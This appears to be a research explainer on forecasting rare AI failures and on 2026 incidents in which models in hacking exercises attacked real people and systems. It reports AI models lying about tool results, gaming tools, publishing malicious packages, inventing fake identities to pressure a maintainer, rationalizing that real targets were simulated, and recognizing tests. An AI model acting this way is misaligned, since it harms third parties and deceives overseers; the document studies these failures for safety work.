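A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming it would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results, in failures per 100,000 replies.

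| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often, an increase that assuming unchanged rates would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become much rarer, but they became more common. Under the team's scoring rule, which gives frequent failures the most weight, these two results nearly canceled out. Replay beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

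The largest error was a forecast 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective test showed that the automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. Replay can therefore reveal a failure that no earlier model showed, although this is only one example and the failure was fairly common.

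### Environment errors and conversation errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after its release:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate) × (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replay of GPT-5.4's conversations)

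The first factor, the environment error, compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the simulation. In the second, the conversation error, only the source of the conversations changes. If one factor is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel, and a forecast can look accurate by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects it ran the model through different software from the real product's, a problem it has since fixed. It still needs to test the fix with a forecast for a later model.

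Conversations also change while a model is in use. In the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developers want to predict. So when OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It wrongly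 picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when GPT-5.4 had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when GPT-5.4 had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labeled as evaluations 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of each set of standard tests, which ranged from honeypots for scheming to programming problems and a mathematics exam. The model mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

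GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it might be scored or watched in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of runs in alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

These figures are good evidence that replay avoids the usual signs of a test. But part of the match comes from the design, since everything in a replayed conversation except the last reply is real. For the same reason, replay can only put a model into situations users have already created.

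### What past traffic cannot contain

The study calculated how common an unknown kind of failure would have to be for its audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations to find it. The team assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. It also allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. A failure that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the threshold is

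θ ≈ 20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.003%

The audit found no new kind of failure, but one with a rate just below the threshold could occur almost 29,000 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI says replay can detect known failures, which a grader looks for one at a time, down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

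More data would lower these limits, but only for situations that occur in the data. Suppose a new model can make payments and its predecessor could not. No old conversation contains a chance to send money to the wrong person, so the replayed rate of that failure will be zero however many conversations the developer uses. The same is true of disabling the company's monitoring if no user ever gave the old model a chance to do it. Honeypots imitate situations like these.

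*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Most are short, and few involve the kind of work that agents now do. The replays still gave a rough idea of which failures were common in recent models, and GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about its real rate. Old conversations can therefore trigger a new failure if they contain the right situation. But prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected with agents than in the others.

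### Making invented scenarios more convincing

Developers still have to invent the situations that past conversations lack, and several groups have tried to make these as convincing as real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested improvements to the auditing tool Petri, which uses a model as its simulator. They showed the model under test a transcript of an audit and one of real use, and asked it to pick the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the audit, and 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

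An earlier version of Petri introduced a realism filter, which scores each step of the simulation and triggers a revision if the score is too low. Ahlqvist and colleagues added two methods. In critique refinement, the simulator drafts four versions of its next step, and a copy of the model under test criticizes each one. The simulator revises every draft twice, and the copy then selects the most realistic. The second method, for coding scenarios, runs the model under test inside the same software that users have, such as Claude Code or Codex, instead of imitating it.

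| Model | All scenarios: standard → critique refinement | Coding scenarios: standard → real agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

In the coding scenarios, real agent software helped more than the filter on every model, though only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the software with critique refinement worked best and raised GPT-5.5's figure to 9%, but the models could still usually identify the audit. This may be partly because honeypots contain unusual events, so the researchers also had Petri recreate 50 ordinary coding sessions from their first messages. In comparisons of each recreation with the original session, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

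Critique refinement improved realism but made the simulator stray from the situation it was supposed to create, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms often didn't account for the purpose of the test. The researchers also tried using a similar amount of computation to run much longer audits. These found worse behavior but were less realistic, so a developer may have to choose between finding more failures and trusting the results.

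More realistic audits also exposed different failures. In the standard audits, harmful requests were often blunt, and Sonnet 4.6 refused them. When the same harm built up gradually during routine work, Sonnet often went along, even after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits. In the standard ones, it had sometimes taken drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when the wrongdoing was blatant and it had no one to consult. The realistic audits seldom combined those two conditions. Unrealistic scenarios can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

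### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

If a test samples only one reply to each query, two queries that both get safe replies look the same, even if one would produce a harmful reply once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) distinguishes them by measuring each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior.

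They then ask how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n exceeds. It is a reasonable guess for the riskiest query in a batch of n. The researchers convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p but has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent scores tends toward one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, which has a location μ and a spread β. In its tail, the chance that a score exceeds ψ is

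P(score > ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)

because 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε when ε is small. Setting this chance to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψₙ = μ + β ln n

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries thus raises the top score by the same amount. In terms of probabilities, this becomes

−ln Q(n) = e^(−μ) · n^(−β)

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the size of the deployment. They chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with the scaling laws that describe how a model's loss falls during training, so the choice is a plausible assumption that they had to check by experiment.

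For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-riskiest, which marks the top 1 in 100, has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). For simplicity, the developer draws the line through these two points. As n grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the formula, it will shrink by a third of its current value each time n grows another tenfold.

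| Queries | Exponent | Riskiest query's elicitation probability | Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | 74% |

The last column follows from the average of p over the whole fitted curve, about 1.3 in a million. An ordinary test with one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures. By the rule of three, that result would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%. The elicitation probabilities allow a far more precise estimate from the same queries, if the curve keeps its shape.

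### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each task, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which doesn't require generating replies.

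The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

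The method also worked fairly well for misaligned choices. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then asked the same model multiple-choice questions under these prompts about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, which are those where no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one.

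Because the forecast is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual queries can change it considerably. The largest deployment in these tests was also at most about a thousand times the size of the test set. The line can easily be extended to billions of queries, but nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

A fixed sentence is also a poor substitute for all the ways a model can give harmful help. Measuring the real elicitation probability takes many replies per query, sometimes an enormous number. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When the model gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

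### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of replies with importance sampling. They steered the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this altered model, and gave each reply a weight to correct for the change. If P is the original model, S the steered one, and h(y) equals 1 for a harmful reply y and 0 for a harmless one, then

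probability of harm = average over y from S of [ P(y) / S(y) ] · h(y)

For instance, suppose the steered model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each is on average 100,000 times more likely under S than under P. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. A thousand replies from the steered model would include about a hundred harmful ones to base the estimate on, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million replies to expect one.

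The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The estimated risk depended heavily on how a request was worded. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised this to 28%. A precise estimate for one query therefore does not reliably predict the risk of another. But after measuring 30% of a large set of reworded requests, the researchers could use extreme value theory to predict the worst risks in the other 70%.

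Some harmful inputs are too rare for anyone to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the general problem, low probability estimation, as estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when random sampling would practically never show it. Wu and Hilton used very small language models and estimated how often random text would make a particular word the model's top prediction. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about four billion times. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

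Two of their methods, both forms of importance sampling, searched for inputs likely to produce the word. Another instead recorded the model's final activations on random inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,000 samples, this would give about four billion combinations. The method then counted how many would produce the word. The searches gave better estimates, but they fail when no one can find an example. Wu and Hilton mention a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate because the function produces every code about equally often.

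This difference also affects training. If a developer trains a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure, and the estimate comes from a search for inputs that cause it, the result is essentially adversarial training and misses the same failures. An estimate based on the model's activations could in principle help reduce failures that no adversary can trigger, such as one that occurs only when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which nobody is known to have found.

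Later work has made both approaches more practical. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches often estimated the probability of the rarest words as exactly zero, while recombining activations tended to overestimate it, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. They instead moved through the space of activations in stages. If a tenth of the remaining samples pass each of six increasingly strict thresholds, for example, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁶. This method was usually more accurate, but a developer who fears underestimates far more than false alarms might still prefer recombining activations.

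Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event often, while keeping it similar enough to the original for the weights to remain stable. They didn't need any examples of the event, only a signal of whether training was getting closer to it. For events rarer than one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling in the settings easiest to verify. On GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 95% of estimates for such events fell within about a factor of 16 of the truth. The largest model they tested had only 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate was for a single prompt.

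These methods need access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only prompts and replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They assembled prompts from random numbers and moved in stages toward those that produced extremely long answers, using as few as 200 queries. The resulting probabilities help compare models on the same random prompts, but they don't indicate how often extremely long answers would occur in practice, because real users don't write such prompts.

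### If the future tail is different

Replay and extrapolation both assume that future rare situations will resemble those in the sample. Jones and colleagues state that their method treats test and deployment queries as draws from the same distribution, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for more capable ones. The effect of rewording on Llama suggests that even a modest change in how people phrase requests could greatly change how risky the riskiest ones are.

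Extrapolation also works only if the risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a model that sometimes gives in to a persuasive request, because slightly less persuasive requests will have slightly lower elicitation probabilities. But the sleeper agents misbehaved every time the cue appeared and almost never otherwise, so the ten riskiest queries in a test without the cue would reveal little about the cue's effect. The forecast risk would be low even if one user in a million typed the cue.

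Wu and Hilton suggest a partial remedy for models that wait for a sign that training is over. The developer would specify a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible future situation at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe on inputs drawn from it. This would require estimation methods that work at extremely low probabilities. Random text of the right length would match the sleeper agents' twelve-character cue about twice in 10²⁴ attempts, but the rarest events on which researchers have checked such methods occur about once in a billion.

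## When real systems were taken for a simulation

In 2026, several AI models that were supposed to attack practice targets attacked real people and organizations instead. These unplanned events tested the coverage of the models' training in a way that no manufactured scenario can. Much of that training had taken place in simulated environments, and the models then encountered real systems in a setting that resembled a simulated exercise. Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly while stating that the real internet was part of a test, whereas developers usually worry that a model will behave well only because it recognizes a test.

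### Internet access by mistake and by design

All these incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking ability. The model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a secret, called the flag. Testers switch off the filters that would normally block such work.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found in July by searching 141,006 of its test runs. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. One outside company had built all four exercises. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration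 had left access open, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In at least one run it deleted a user's account.
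- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target on the internet and broke into an unrelated system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs a model acted against real people or organizations. Nine of these runs involved Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented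 several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic's prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access, which implied that any website they reached was fake. AISI's system prompt contained no such claim and invited the model to install extra software. Mythos 5 still described the people it was targeting as "personas," so a false prompt can't fully explain why models took real systems for a simulation.

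The rates were also very different. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its 43 runs for AISI, while Anthropic's first search found six such runs in 141,006, or about 0.004%. AISI's challenge was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the model to think no permitted solution existed. But it also overstepped in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Someone who knew only the average rate in ordinary tests would have had almost no warning of AISI's result.

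### From belief to biased reasoning

In Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 tried to open an account with the software registry and met a check designed to keep out bots. It wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." One step later, it reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the registry were real, then decided that the registry was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, it decided this because it didn't recognize the authorities that had certified its connections, though they were genuine, and because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

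In July, Anthropic accepted these statements. It wrote that the model believed, arguably with good reason, that it was in a simulation, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but maintained that the setup had contributed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based only on the model's own statements. It now called the reasoning biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what it was already doing.

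In one of several experiments that led to this change, Anthropic showed each piece of output that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% that way. In 72% of its steps it treated the output as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

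This comparison alone has an innocent explanation, because someone with good reason to think they are in a simulation will interpret each new detail accordingly. But Mythos 5's answers also changed over time. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That share fell to around 15% within a couple of hundred steps and was near zero when the model published the package, although it had been dealing with real websites throughout.

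The model's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding anyway.

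Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found hints of doubt that did not appear in its written reasoning. It considers this evidence weak because the tool that translates activations into text sometimes produces details that have no basis in the activations. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

### Changing the evidence before the model

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its surroundings were fake, convincing it they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by resampling, which meant returning to a chosen point in the run, editing what Mythos 5 had just seen, and letting it continue while another model imitated the tools.

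When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added technical signs that the connection was real. With these signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. In one run it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway. It abandoned the original route every time only when a line stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the package instead.

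Reminding the model which systems were in scope worked well only if the reminder was recent. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped in 90% of runs. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started.

The other models responded to different evidence. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record of the company's years-old web address made almost no difference. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and in most of that 23% the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

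In the July report, the internal research model had seemed to be the success because it stopped by itself after recognizing a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. The model always stopped when Anthropic began its next thought with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

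*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on the AISI incident. When a long run no longer fits in a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the internet was live. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it resume the task with simulated tools.

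With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it continued in three of 25 runs.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that supported neither answer. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never target a stranger, so this person couldn't be a stranger. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a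 lack of ability doesn't explain them.

### The combination nobody had tested

Anthropic had not foreseen anything this severe from its checks before release. The company admits that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the rules. Each feature is easy to imagine alone, but there are far too many combinations to test. The incidents also involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with up to about 2,000 actions in a run. Anthropic has added misconfigured exercises to its tests and is adapting them to runs of thousands of turns, but it expects that other gaps remain.

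Both discovery and transfer failed here. Mythos 5 could often judge correctly that an attack was unacceptable and then carry it out anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this. If they are right, a developer who checks a model's values by asking about them could greatly overestimate coverage.

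### What training had contained

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes for cases where the model excused bad conduct by saying that its surroundings were simulated. It found this in about 0.025% of episodes. Most came from a group of tasks in which the model operated websites or applications through their graphical interfaces. In some of these tasks, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, so the model tried whatever else it could. It made up data, guessed passwords and reset other people's accounts. In one task, it paid for a ticket with a coworker's credit card after noting that this might be financial misuse but that it was in a sandbox anyway.

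The model was right about the sandbox, because the websites were imitations. Such training could still teach a model to act recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is real, and that model will do harm the first time it mistakes a real system for a simulation. But the behavior became rarer as training went on, which suggests that the rewards as a whole did not encourage it. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

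Anthropic did find that training on early versions of what it calls alignment environments reduced the problem. In one kind, the developers take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

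To measure the effect, the company took a checkpoint from midway through the reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger set of alignment environments. It then tested the resulting model on 12 held-out scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a grader scored the responses from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
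| Final model, as released | 4.1 |
| Trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

This is fairly good evidence that manufactured situations can increase coverage of a failure developers hadn't been tracking. But the held-out scenarios were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how the retrained model would treat real systems.

### Replications and newer models

Both organizations then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how common the behavior was. Anthropic used misconfigured exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran them on a realistic simulated internet. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model, for example, faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. AISI wrote 100 varied scenarios and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected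 with the exercise.

| Model | Severe harm in Anthropic's exercise | Attempted delivery in AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 32% |

The columns measure different things. Anthropic's definition of harm is broader, and the model that ran its scenarios was trying to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic's percentages are probably higher than a fixed scenario would produce. AISI's zero for Opus 5.5 comes from 300 runs, so by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 1% even in these scenarios.

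When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, while the other models' reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because a more capable model with the same attitude might have overcome the obstacles.

Newer Claude models clearly did better on both tests. Their behavior outside tests is harder to infer from these results, because recognizing an artificial situation can make a model more or less likely to cause harm. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack because it sees no victim. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model had written that the environment or at least its people were fake. It was right, so the test may overestimate how often the model would harm real people. GPT-6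 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% result especially difficult to interpret.

Evaluation awareness, by contrast, tends to make a test underestimate the danger. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, raised it much more often. A model as dangerous as Mythos 5 would also have a 0% attack rate if it recognized every such test and held back, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real.

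Realistic wording might not solve this, because capture-the-flag exercises normally contain simulated machines. AISI therefore has to simulate an exercise that is itself partly simulated, and the model may be right about one simulation and wrong about the other.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident in October, on the same day as the institute's. It called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty," according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether better training or evaluation awareness explained the later improvement. AISI is more cautious than this suggests, and says only that its data can't separate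 the two explanations.

METR, an independent evaluator, agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. In October, AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for review.

### Did simulations teach the models to discount real stakes?

Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulated, its models may lean toward concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Such a conclusion could even be reasonable. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 similar situations in a model's experience were simulated, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the situation is real are then

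(1 / 999) × 100 ≈ 0.1

which is a probability of about 9%. A model could weigh the evidence fairly and still bet on a simulation.

However, a 9% chance of attacking strangers is reason enough to stop, and Mythos 5's own estimate of 5% should have been too. Heavy use of simulations might explain the mistaken belief, but it doesn't explain the recklessness. Perhaps the model learned from simulated tasks that harm in such settings doesn't count. The excuses that Anthropic found in training fit this explanation, and inserting statements into the research model's reasoning showed that what a model says about reality can affect what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which suggests that such reasoning also occurs outside tests.

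Other evidence counts against simulations as the main cause. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and attacked anyway, assuming it was authorized. The early Opus 4.6 treated strangers' machines as part of the exercise but never described its surroundings as simulated. Late in training, Opus 5 excused bad conduct as simulated slightly more often than Mythos 5 did in comparable tasks (0.21% against 0.14%), yet it behaved much better in both replications.

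These models were all trying to finish a task. Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesize that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion allows them to complete the task. This would explain why all the invalid arguments supported the same conclusion and why Mythos 5 made more of them as its attack went on. The hypothesis is further supported by a test of the internal research model. When Anthropic gave the model a way to abandon the exercise without penalty after its target had disappeared, it always did so within four turns.

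Anthropic also trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments in which models could earn reward by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models attacked in any run. Rewarding success by any means can produce this kind of behavior. This training was deliberately extreme, however, and in normal training, milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common over time. When they appeared, the most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check (42% of flagged episodes), and the excuse "this isn't real" accounted for only 0.5%.

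The two explanations are compatible, since pressure to finish could give a model the motive and a history of simulations could give it the excuse. On present evidence the motive seems to matter more, because models found other excuses when they knew the target was real. The experiment with alignment environments also supports this, because adding those environments reduced biased reasoning even though they were artificial too. What a simulation rewards therefore probably matters more than how many simulations a model has seen.

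Developers can also avoid wording that gives a model an excuse to treat a real system as simulated. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If the connection turns out to work, the claim that the model has no access becomes evidence that the internet is fake, while the instruction not to access it still applies.
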